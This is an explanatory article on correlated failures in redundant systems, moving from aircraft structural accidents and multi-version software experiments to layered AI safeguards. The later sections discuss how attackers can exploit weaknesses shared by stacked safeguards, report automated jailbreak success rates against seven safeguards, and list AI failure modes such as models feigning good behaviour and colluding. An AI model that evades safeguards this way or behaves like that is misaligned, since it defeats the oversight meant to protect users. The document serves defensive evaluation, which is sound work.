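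Laboratories may also underestimate the differences between batches. *Design Allowables from Regression Models Using Data from Several Batches* (1996) reported that combining all the batches at each test condition was the usual approach for composites, even though the variation between them was not negligible. According to MIL-HDBK-17-1F, combining batches this way can produce overly optimistic values, and it is preferable to spread a fixed number of specimens over as many batches as possible. But testing a new batch costs much more than testing a few extra specimens from an old one.

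Even batches labelled as separate may have a lot in common. Wichita State University (2025) addressed this problem in its analysis of a carbon-fibre composite made by Toray. Manufacturers typically produce the material for a qualification programme within two or three weeks, and several batches may contain ingredients from the same production run. The tests then show less variation than the manufacturer will see over years of production.

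The remedy is to assume more variation than the laboratory measured. If the standard deviation is below 4% of the mean, the analyst raises it to 6%. Between 4% and 8%, the analyst halves the measured percentage and adds 4 percentage points. A figure above 8% stays as it is. Wichita State University describes this as a temporary measure until roughly 8 to 15 production batches are available, and gives users both the adjusted and the unadjusted values. Analysts can't use the adjustment if a statistical test shows differences between batches. They then need a method that models the batches separately, and that method can be too conservative.

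Adjusting for doubt about whether the batches were really separate can lower the design strength more than switching from B-basis to A-basis would. For thirty specimens with a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 3, the B-basis value is 94.7 and the A-basis value is 90.8. If the adjustment raises the standard deviation to 6, the B-basis value falls to 89.3.

### A weak member is not a broken one

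A member that falls short of its design value will not necessarily break. Limit load is the highest load that designers expect the aeroplane to meet, and a rod 5% weaker than its B-basis value can still carry its share of about 1.4 times that load.

This margin is large for the example material. With thirty specimens, its B-basis value is 91.1, so the stress at limit load is at most 60.7, almost eight standard deviations below the mean strength. If strength followed a bell curve, the chance that an undamaged member would be that weak would be less than one in 100 trillion. No laboratory could confirm such a figure, and the true chance depends on rare defects that a bell curve doesn't describe. Still, the figure suggests that ordinary variation in the material will seldom break a sound member. Cracks, corrosion, accidental damage and manufacturing faults are more likely causes of failure.

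Using B-basis values for a redundant member therefore leaves most of the factor of safety in place, even if the reasoning behind 90% is wrong for a particular structure. For a single member made of this material, the A-basis value is at least 1.5 times the stress at limit load. For a redundant member designed with B-basis values, that minimum falls to about 1.39.

Once one of the three rods in the example has broken, however, limit load would put each survivor at its full design value, with no factor of safety left. There is up to a 19% chance that at least one survivor is too weak, as with any two independent rods designed to B-basis values. The weakness would matter only if the structure met a load close to its limit before crews found the damage, which is unlikely if they find it quickly. The danger is greatest when whatever broke the first rod has also damaged the others. The FAA notes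 that fatigue can crack similar parts under similar stress at about the same stage of an aeroplane's life, and that the cracks are at first too small for normal inspections to find reliably. Redundant structure has failed in a similar way in several accidents.

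## What happened when redundant aircraft structure failed together?

In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost half of its tailplane near Lusaka, Zambia, and in 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost much of its cabin roof over Hawaii. Both aeroplanes had structure meant to contain the damage if one part broke, but that structure failed too. The FAA responded with new rules on cracking, but it did not withdraw the B-basis allowance.

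### Fail-safe design before 1978

American rules of the time gave manufacturers two ways to guard against fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads. They could show that a part would stay free of fatigue cracks throughout its service life, or make the structure fail-safe, meaning it would survive the failure of any single main element. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, a review of the Lusaka accident, the Comet airliner crashes of the 1950s cast doubt on the first method, and fail-safe design became the usual approach.

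A manufacturer could prove by calculation alone that a structure was fail-safe. Wilkinson (1979) noted in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, the official British report on the Lusaka accident, that neither American nor British law required fatigue tests for such structures. The American rule itself did not mention inspections to find the first failure, although an appendix recommended them.

### How the 707 lost its backup load path

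On 14 May 1977, the 707 was approaching Lusaka in good weather, carrying freight. Shortly after the crew lowered the flaps for landing, the right half of the tailplane broke off. The aeroplane dived into the ground from about 800 feet, and all six people on board died.

The tailplane's rear spar carried about 95% of its load. On the earliest 707s, this spar had two chords (also called spar caps). Boeing tested that design by breaking a special pin at the end of the top chord, and the rest of the tailplane held. The 707-300 had a larger tailplane with higher loads, so Boeing added a third chord halfway between the other two as a backup. This chord lay where bending causes almost no stress, and its attachment pin was a loose fit, so it would carry no load in normal service and fatigue could not weaken it before it was needed.

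Flight tests then showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin took more load and passed it through a row of fasteners into the top chord. A crack started at the eleventh fastener hole and grew for about 7,200 flights until the top chord broke. The rest of the spar probably lasted at most another 100 flights.

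The designers had assumed that if the top chord broke, its load would move down to the backup chord and along it into the fuselage. But a stump of the top chord was still attached to the fuselage, and about 30% of the bending load went back up into it. This load pulled the backup chord's upper flange across the grain of the metal, the direction in which the chord was weaker. The flange tore, and the crack turned down through the backup chord.

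Two of Boeing's precautions contributed to this. When load can take two paths, more of it goes through the stiffer one. Boeing had joined the top and backup chords with thick plates near the fuselage so that load could cross over if the top attachment failed. These plates stiffened the stump. The loose pin that protected the backup chord from fatigue made the intended path less stiff.

After the accident, Boeing loaded tailplanes from two retired 707s. The most informative tests were these:

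| Damage before the test | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top attachment pin removed | 67% of a severe gust load | No damage |
| First ten skin fasteners removed | Full load of the Lusaka approach | No damage |
| Top chord cut where the crack had been | Full load of the Lusaka approach | Skin fasteners failed and the upper part of the spar's web fractured |
| Damage left from earlier tests | 80% of the gust load | Both spars broke |

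The first test resembles the failure Boeing analysed when it certified the design. The spar finally broke at a load about 35% above the estimated load on the approach, so the load in the first test was probably about 10% above that estimate. The tailplane could therefore survive a break at the pin, but a break about 36 centimetres further out caused serious damage at an ordinary landing load.

When the top chord broke, the redirected load created the stress that broke its backup. Wilkinson found small fatigue cracks in the backup chord, but they came from stresses that would not have existed in the intact spar, so shared aging did not cause the two failures. Tests of each chord alone could not have revealed that one break would cause the other, however many specimens Boeing used.

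### Why inspectors missed the crack

Boeing recommended an external visual check every 1,800 flying hours and allowed 24 minutes on each side of the tailplane for this and several other items. Boeing expected inspectors to find a completely broken chord, because the backup was supposed to hold until the next check. A partial crack was practically invisible, even with a dye that helps reveal cracks.

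The aeroplane had flown 662 hours in 176 flights since its last such check. At that rate, checks 1,800 hours apart would be about 480 flights apart. The backup lasted at most 100 flights, so an inspector had at best about a one in five chance of seeing the broken chord in time.

A more thorough internal inspection covered a quarter of the fleet at a time, and inspectors could not see the front of the spar up close. Inspections after the accident found cracks in the same spar on 38 of 521 aircraft, or 7% of the fleet.

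### Had engineers trusted redundancy too far?

Wilkinson thought the industry's case for fail-safe design had been too optimistic. Manufacturers and airlines argued that a fail-safe aeroplane needed no fixed service life, because inspections and experience across the fleet would expose problems before they became critical. He thought the Lusaka accident weakened this argument because an unforeseen long-term problem had developed and stayed hidden until the investigation.

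He also pointed out that a structure with one backup is fail-safe only until the first failure. A damaged structure usually has much less reserve strength, so the time left to find the break is short compared with the aeroplane's normal life.

His criticism of Boeing was more limited. He called the backup chord and its plates a responsible attempt to cover the failure the designers considered most likely. Their mistake was to carry over assumptions from the older two-chord tailplane, which behaved similarly when intact but very differently once its top chord broke. He recommended that regulators reassess old test data whenever a design changes significantly, and that manufacturers review each type again midway through its service life.

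### The 1978 damage tolerance amendment

On 1 December 1978 the FAA issued Amendment 25-45, which introduced damage tolerance into the fatigue rule for new large aeroplanes. Manufacturers could no longer rely on a backup member without working out how long it would last. They had to analyse how cracks would grow and what loads the cracked structure could still carry, and then set inspections or other procedures to prevent a catastrophic failure.

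The top chord at Lusaka shows how such an analysis can help. The crack took some 3,500 flights to cross the chord's exposed upper surface. After the accident, the FAA ordered inspections of this part of the 707-300 every 375 flights, which would have allowed about nine inspections while a similar crack crossed the surface. It had already called for eddy-current tests, which use electric currents to find cracks that the eye misses. The FAA later required a fourth chord as well, so the remedy for this aeroplane combined closer inspection with more redundancy.

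The industry was already discussing alternatives to fail-safe design before Lusaka, and the FAA says many regard the accident as the final catalyst for the change. Aeroplane types certified earlier, including the 737, received supplemental inspection programmes based on the same ideas. But these programmes left out structure, such as the 737's fuselage skin, whose damage was supposed to be obvious without a special inspection.

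### How small cracks defeated the 737's crack-stoppers

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept overboard and died, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The crew landed the aeroplane on Maui.

The aircraft's fuselage panels overlapped by about three inches in a lap joint. An adhesive was supposed to carry the load from cabin pressure across the joint, which also had three rows of rivets. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the adhesive was difficult to apply properly. It sometimes cured too early, or moisture condensed in the joint during assembly, and some areas never bonded. Moisture then got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which loosened more of the bond.

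Where the adhesive failed, the rivets had to carry the load. The tapered holes for their heads went through the full thickness of the outer skin, leaving a sharp edge where stress concentrated. The aeroplane had made 89,680 flights, averaging about 24 minutes each. Pressurising and depressurising the cabin on every flight loaded neighbouring holes in much the same way, and cracks developed at many of them, a condition known as multiple site damage.

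The fuselage also had tear straps, strips meant to stop a running crack so that the skin would flap open and release the pressure safely. The damage should have spanned less than two frame spacings, or about 40 inches, according to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*. The section that tore away was more than five times that length.

Searchers never recovered the lost section, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to infer how the tear began. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), the board concluded that many small cracks along one lap joint had quickly joined up. It believed that cracking, loose tear straps or both had prevented the controlled release of pressure. Tear straps can stop a single crack that runs into sound skin, but they are much less effective if the skin ahead is already cracked at a series of holes. The joint and the straps also both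 depended on adhesive, so poor bonding could weaken them at the same time.

Boeing had tested half a fuselage section for two expected service lifetimes without producing fatigue cracks. The NTSB thought this was probably because the section was well bonded. The test had covered the joint and straps together, but not in the condition some aeroplanes would reach in service.

### Why the inspections failed at Aloha

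The assumption that the skin would flap open safely also reduced inspections of the skin. Boeing expected a torn skin to be obvious, so the supplemental programme did not require specific inspections of it. If the tear straps failed to contain a crack, the aeroplane lost a protection that had justified fewer inspections.

There had been other warnings. In 1972 Boeing published instructions for inspecting the joints, which it extended to fatigue cracks in 1974 and upgraded to an alert in 1987. The FAA then required inspections of only the pair of joints it considered most likely to crack, and a different joint failed on Flight 243.

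Aloha's aeroplanes went through about one and a half times as many pressure cycles between major inspections as Boeing had assumed, and those cycles cause fatigue in a fuselage. Aloha did these inspections every 15,000 flying hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights were so short that its aeroplanes made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. The airline also split each major inspection into 52 separate packages, so nobody assessed the whole structure at once.

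Inspectors had little formal training in methods such as eddy-current testing, and staff had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal. On the day of the accident, a passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but did not tell the crew.

The NTSB mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme but also criticised the FAA and Boeing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, one board member dissented because he thought the whole airline system shared responsibility for acting too late on ageing aeroplanes.

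### The rules on widespread fatigue damage

Inspections work well for a single crack that grows slowly from a detectable size to a dangerous one, but less well for multiple site damage, where small cracks that are hard to detect can suddenly join into a long one. The FAA uses the term "widespread fatigue damage" when cracking has spread so far that the structure can no longer carry its required residual loads.

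Amendment 25-96 to the fatigue rule required manufacturers to show, with enough evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the aeroplane's design service goal, the period of use they had designed it for. The FAA also lists mandatory corrosion control programmes and a rule on assessing fuselage repairs among the responses to the Aloha accident.

In November 2010 the FAA issued a separate rule on widespread fatigue damage. It introduced a "limit of validity", the number of flights or flying hours for which the engineering evidence supports the aeroplane's maintenance programme. An airline cannot keep flying an aeroplane beyond this limit just because regular inspections have found nothing. The rule therefore ended the indefinite service life that Wilkinson had questioned three decades earlier.

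### Why the B-basis allowance survived

None of these changes removed the lower material guarantee for redundant structure. The FAA wrote the 99% and 90% figures into section 25.613 through Amendment 25-72 in 1990, two years after the Aloha accident. The amendment also covered the fatigue rule, and its preamble discusses how damage tolerance differs from fail-safe design. The FAA was therefore considering the weaknesses of fail-safe structure when it set the lower figure, and it kept that figure when it revised section 25.613 in 2003.

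This sequence does not prove that the FAA weighed the 90% figure against the accidents. Wilkinson's four recommendations do not concern material strength values, and neither do the NTSB recommendations that the FAA considers most important. The rules are at least consistent with treating material scatter and shared damage as separate problems.

The evidence from Lusaka supports that separation. Wilkinson reported that samples from every element of the broken spar met the material specification. A stricter material guarantee might have delayed the accident, but it would not have corrected the mistake about where the load would go.

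For the example material with thirty specimens, designing to A-basis instead of B-basis values lowers the stress by about 7%. Fatigue cracks in metal often grow at a rate proportional to the third or fourth power of stress, so they would grow 20% to 25% more slowly. If the top chord had been designed to B-basis values, switching to A-basis values would, by a rough estimate, have delayed its break from 7,200 flights to between 9,000 and 9,700. The partial crack would have been just as hard to see, and the backup chord would still have been pulled in its weaker direction.

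## Why might AI safeguards fail together?

When one chord broke on the 707 near Lusaka, its backup could not carry the added load. AI safeguards can miss the same cases even though they do not pass load to one another, for at least four reasons. Some cases are hard for any layer to recognise. Developers may build several layers from the same data or models. A person who wants a harmful answer can search for a weakness that the layers share. One setup mistake can disable several layers at once.

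Whether failures are independent matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safety techniques, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same cases, they would all fail together 10% of the time.

### Hard cases

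Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 20% are hard. Two layers each miss 2% of the easy requests and 42% of the hard ones, or 10% overall (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42%). Separate teams built the layers from separate parts, and within each group of requests the two layers' misses are independent.

Both layers then miss 0.04% of the easy requests (2% of 2%) and about 17.6% of the hard ones (42% of 42%). The joint miss rate over all requests is 0.8 × 0.04% + 0.2 × 17.6%, or about 3.6%. Multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates would have given 1%.

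The two answers differ because 84% of the requests that the first layer misses are hard. The second layer therefore misses 36% of the requests that the first layer missed, instead of its usual 10%. In the earlier formula for joint failures, this corresponds to a phi of about 0.28, although the layers have nothing in common except the requests they receive.

Further layers of the same kind also help less than multiplication suggests:

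| Layers, each missing 10% | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.62% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.26% |

Almost everything that gets past the second layer is hard to stop, so each additional layer stops about 58% of what reaches it instead of 90%. A developer would need four of these layers to get the joint miss rate below 1%.

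Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule. They studied programs that different people write to the same specification, so that correct programs can outvote a faulty one. For each input, they considered the share of all such programs that would fail on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this share the input's difficulty. For two programs chosen at random,

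P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the example, the average difficulty is 10%, which gives 1% when squared. The variance adds 2.56%, for a total of 3.56%. A variance cannot be negative, so separately written programs cannot, on average, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They can match that rate only if every input is equally difficult.

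A low failure rate is no evidence that layers fail independently. Suppose two layers miss cases only in one rare group, which makes up 1% of all cases, and each misses half of that group. Each layer then misses only 0.5% of all cases. If their misses are independent within the group, both layers miss 0.25% of all cases, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% predicted by multiplying their overall failure rates.

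Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they calculated results for several assumed patterns. In one of them, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it would take seventeen programs to reach that rate.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood considers components whose chance of failure varies with their operating conditions. Redundant sets of such components are less reliable than they would be if the components failed independently, because harsh conditions make all of them more likely to fail.

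### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Before anyone had properly tested the assumption of independence, some software engineers proposed a credit much like the B-basis allowance. Knight and Leveson describe the argument in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If several programs voted, the argument went, each could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

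Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for every program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

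They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply fewer than 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

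Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Phi for these failures is only about 0.40, yet adding the first program to the second would have given no protection against the fault.

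In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest another possible explanation, which is that testing easily finds ordinary slips and leaves the subtle faults that many people make. If so, better testing would make each program more reliable, but the programs would share a larger proportion of their remaining failures. The same could happen to AI safeguards if developers fix the misses that are easiest to find.

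The experiment was limited to one problem and to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other applications, and they did not conclude that redundancy was useless. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs in the same experiment, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

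### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that the same inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If two teams deliberately use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and

P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

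The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, two different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the first layer is unchanged, but the second misses 12% of the requests that are easy for the first and only 2% of those that are hard for it. The second layer still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.36%, about a tenth of the rate for two similar layers.

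Even a poor layer can be worth adding if its misses follow a different pattern. A layer that misses 30% of requests, easy and hard alike, has three times the miss rate of either similar layer. Pairing it with one of them gives a joint miss rate of 3%, compared with 3.6% for the similar pair. If it missed 40%, the joint rate would be 4%, and the developer would do better with two similar layers.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation of difficulty in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues describe the second case as rather contrived. Using different methods will probably help, but how much it helps has to be measured.

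When Littlewood and colleagues were writing in 2001, aviation's software guidelines let a company use separately written programs in place of some standard checks only if it demonstrated the specific benefit. By contrast, the B-basis allowance requires no proof of independence.

Airbus used differently written programs in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on this. Boeing decided against the practice for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

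### Similar data, models and graders

AI layers may have much more in common than the students' programs did. Two classifiers may start from the same base model, or learn from examples that the same grader labelled. If the grader mistakes a certain kind of harmful request for a harmless one, both classifiers learn to let such requests through.

The best evidence on shared errors covers language models in general, not safeguards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

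| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different makers and architectures. On Helm, accuracy made more difference than a shared company did. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying safeguards from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

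These percentages can't substitute for phi. A safeguard usually has only two possible answers, so two safeguards that are both wrong about a request necessarily agree. The reliability of a stack depends on how often both are wrong. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and models with nothing in common might still pick the same ones.

A hiring simulation in the same study more closely resembles a stack of safeguards. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they suited none of the jobs, but the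 gap shows that 20 similar opinions can add much less than 20 independent ones.

Shared errors can also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from its own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar bias using a different measure of similarity, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A developer who uses similar models as monitor and grader may therefore never see some of the monitor's misses, because the grader counts those cases as harmless.

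It is hard to tell whether safeguards fail together because of shared origin or because of case difficulty. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tried to separate the two using language models as judges, which decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. 5.2% of the actions got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the link between judges' misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and what counted as a miss. The rest may come from shared origin, or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

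The remedy depends on the cause, even though the joint miss rate does not. A new base model for one layer may help if both layers inherited the same blind spot. If the requests are hard for every language model, a new base model will do little, and the developer needs a layer that works in some other way.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that layers trained on separate data still protect the same model. Several safeguards depend on how that model normally behaves, so an input that makes it behave unusually could mislead them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a possibility to test, since safeguards can miss the same input for other reasons.

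### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system itself behave safely. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. These were:

- safety costs more than developers will pay
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early on to feign good behaviour
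- AI systems collude with each other
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes misbehaviour in many other areas
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

For each of the 49 combinations, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the condition could plausibly defeat the technique. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory. The table gives counts of the marks in their summary.

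| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
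| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside a model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and the results train a stronger system | 2 | 0 |

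AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap completely, with the same six conditions marked for both. Human feedback shares all of these except collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on. Scientist AI overlaps least. Its one definite weakness is cost, which it shares only with iterated amplification. Debate and representation engineering also complement each other well, because the only condition marked for both is the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations.

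The cheap techniques that developers can easily combine therefore share the most weaknesses. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique with different weaknesses, even if it fails more often on its own. The same reasoning favoured the layer that missed 30% of all requests.

The marks show only that two techniques could fail under the same condition, not how likely the condition is to arise or how likely both techniques are to fail if it does. Dung and Mai also deliberately chose conditions broad enough to affect many techniques, which makes some overlap likely. Their text and table are inconsistent in places. For example, they count a jump in capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table.

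The comparison is relevant to refusal training, because developers can use human or AI feedback to teach a model to refuse. It is less relevant to the other safeguards in a stack, because Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a badly aligned model. They consider those measures promising additions because the measures work so differently from the techniques they compared.

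### A person who looks for what the layers share

Gusts hit weak wings no more often than strong ones, but people can choose which requests to send. In the example with easy and hard requests, the joint miss rate of 3.6% holds only if one request in five is hard. Someone who sends only hard requests gets 17.6% of them past both layers.

Phi would not reveal this. The layers' misses are independent within the hard group, so phi is zero there, even though the joint miss rate is about five times the overall figure. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If each attempt were independent, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of ten hard requests gets through, compared with 30% for ten requests drawn from the ordinary mix.

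An attacker can find a way past several safeguards with less effort if they share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research on combined classifiers, in which an attacker who exploits a property common to all of them defeats the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one. Yang's tests involved no such attacker, and he warns that his figures describe a fixed set of actions, not the worst an attacker could achieve.

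During the search, however, a monitor may notice the repeated attempts before one succeeds. Changing a request to get past one layer may also make it easier for another layer to catch. Both advantages depend on the layers responding to different signs of harm, which also lowers the joint miss rate for ordinary requests.

### One fault that removes several layers

Redundant parts can also fail together because of something outside them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed after a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For an AI stack, the equivalent could be a misconfigured test, or a setting that switches off the safeguards for certain users.

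Suppose such a fault disables every layer in 0.5% of cases. Otherwise the layers work normally, and each independently misses 10%. The joint miss rate is then

0.5% + 99.5% × joint miss rate when the layers are working

The fault raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.5% for two layers and from 0.1% to 0.6% for three. Adding more layers, however good, cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. The fault causes most of the joint misses in a stack of three, but phi between any two layers is only about 0.04, so a developer who checked the layers in pairs could easily overlook the fault.

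Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. They often describe it with a "beta factor", the chance that whatever made one part fail also makes the others fail. In this example, the beta factor is about 5%.

Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either. If the tester always uses a correctly configured stack, the tests include none of the affected cases. Even a random sample of 299 real cases has a 22% chance of missing them all.

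Yang documented a minor fault of this kind in 2026. He requested Claude Opus 5 for one of his judges, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a record of which model had answered each call. The fault affected only one layer, which kept giving verdicts. But three of Yang's four main judges came from the same vendor and ran through the same software, so an outage or a wrong setting there could have affected all three. His remaining layer, a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, does not use a language model and would have kept working.

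## How often do AI safeguards fail together in tests?

In Yang's October 2026 study, two AI judges both missed the same action far more often than independent layers would have. When Yang replaced one judge with his fixed rules, the pair did about as well as independent layers would. Yang did not test attackers who adapted to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed had published tests against such attackers in August, and found that a stack of six safeguards was only modestly better than its best member.

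### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people often confuse.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | Attacks each layer separately, with prompts tailored to that layer | Whether the same harmful tasks get past both layers |
| Same prompt | Gives every layer an identical prompt | Whether the layers miss the same inputs |
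| Assembled stack | Attacks all the layers at once, as deployed | What an attacker achieves against the real system |

Two layers can be vulnerable to the same forbidden task but to different wordings of it. If each layer catches the wording that beat the other, neither wording gets through the stack. An attacker may still find a third wording that beats both, and only an attack on the assembled stack would reveal it.

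The earlier formula for joint failures requires a phi measured by giving the layers identical prompts. If a tester attacks each layer separately and uses the resulting phi, the formula won't estimate how often the layers fail together on the same prompt.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

Most of the tests used Vicuna-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters and weak refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because shared failures can't be measured if the safeguards never fail. They used an automated search to try to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests. The search had information about which safeguard was in place. They ran it three times with different random starts, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard. A separate AI model graded the answers.

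Two of the safeguards were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The last column below comes from 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model relies on its own training | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | Added instructions encourage the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
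| Early probe | Reads activity at an early stage of processing | 75% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | Looks for odd text, without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Middle probe | Reads activity at a middle stage | 73% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks statistically unlikely text | 72% | 8% |
| Perturbation check | Tries several altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | A separate AI model checks the request and the answer | 3% | 26% |

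Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference to the attacker. The perturbation check helped a little, and the guard classifier stopped nearly every attack.

The grader changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated judgments. That is far too little to explain the gap between 3% and 74%, but enough to make the small differences among the other safeguards uncertain.

### The same behaviours

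The safeguards other than the guard classifier form fifteen pairs. Their phi values for the same behaviours ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

But even without safeguards, two runs of the same attack agreed at an average phi of 0.62, because the attack tended to succeed on the same requests both times. Five of the fifteen safeguard pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026. An excess that small means little, since phi between unprotected runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

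Much of the overlap came from case difficulty, which here means how readily the model itself gives a harmful answer to a request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average phi among the fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A different statistical method attributed 83% of the association to difficulty.

In this experiment, the overlap could not be traced to anything that particular pairs of safeguards had in common, but this does not show that the safeguards were independent.

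The guard classifier's pairs had much lower phi values, between 0.01 and 0.11, but a low phi doesn't necessarily mean that two safeguards work well together when their miss rates are very unequal. With miss rates of 3% and 72%, phi cannot exceed about 0.11, which is the value for the guard classifier and the likelihood filter. Every request that got past the guard classifier therefore also got past the likelihood filter, so the filter contributed nothing to the pair.

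### The same prompts

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all the searches and gave each one to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a phi of 1 with each other, but only because neither blocked any prompts, so both results were those of the unprotected model. The anomaly filter blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard classifier 786.

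Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts. Without that comparison, a tester can't distinguish two safeguards that share a weakness from two that do nothing.

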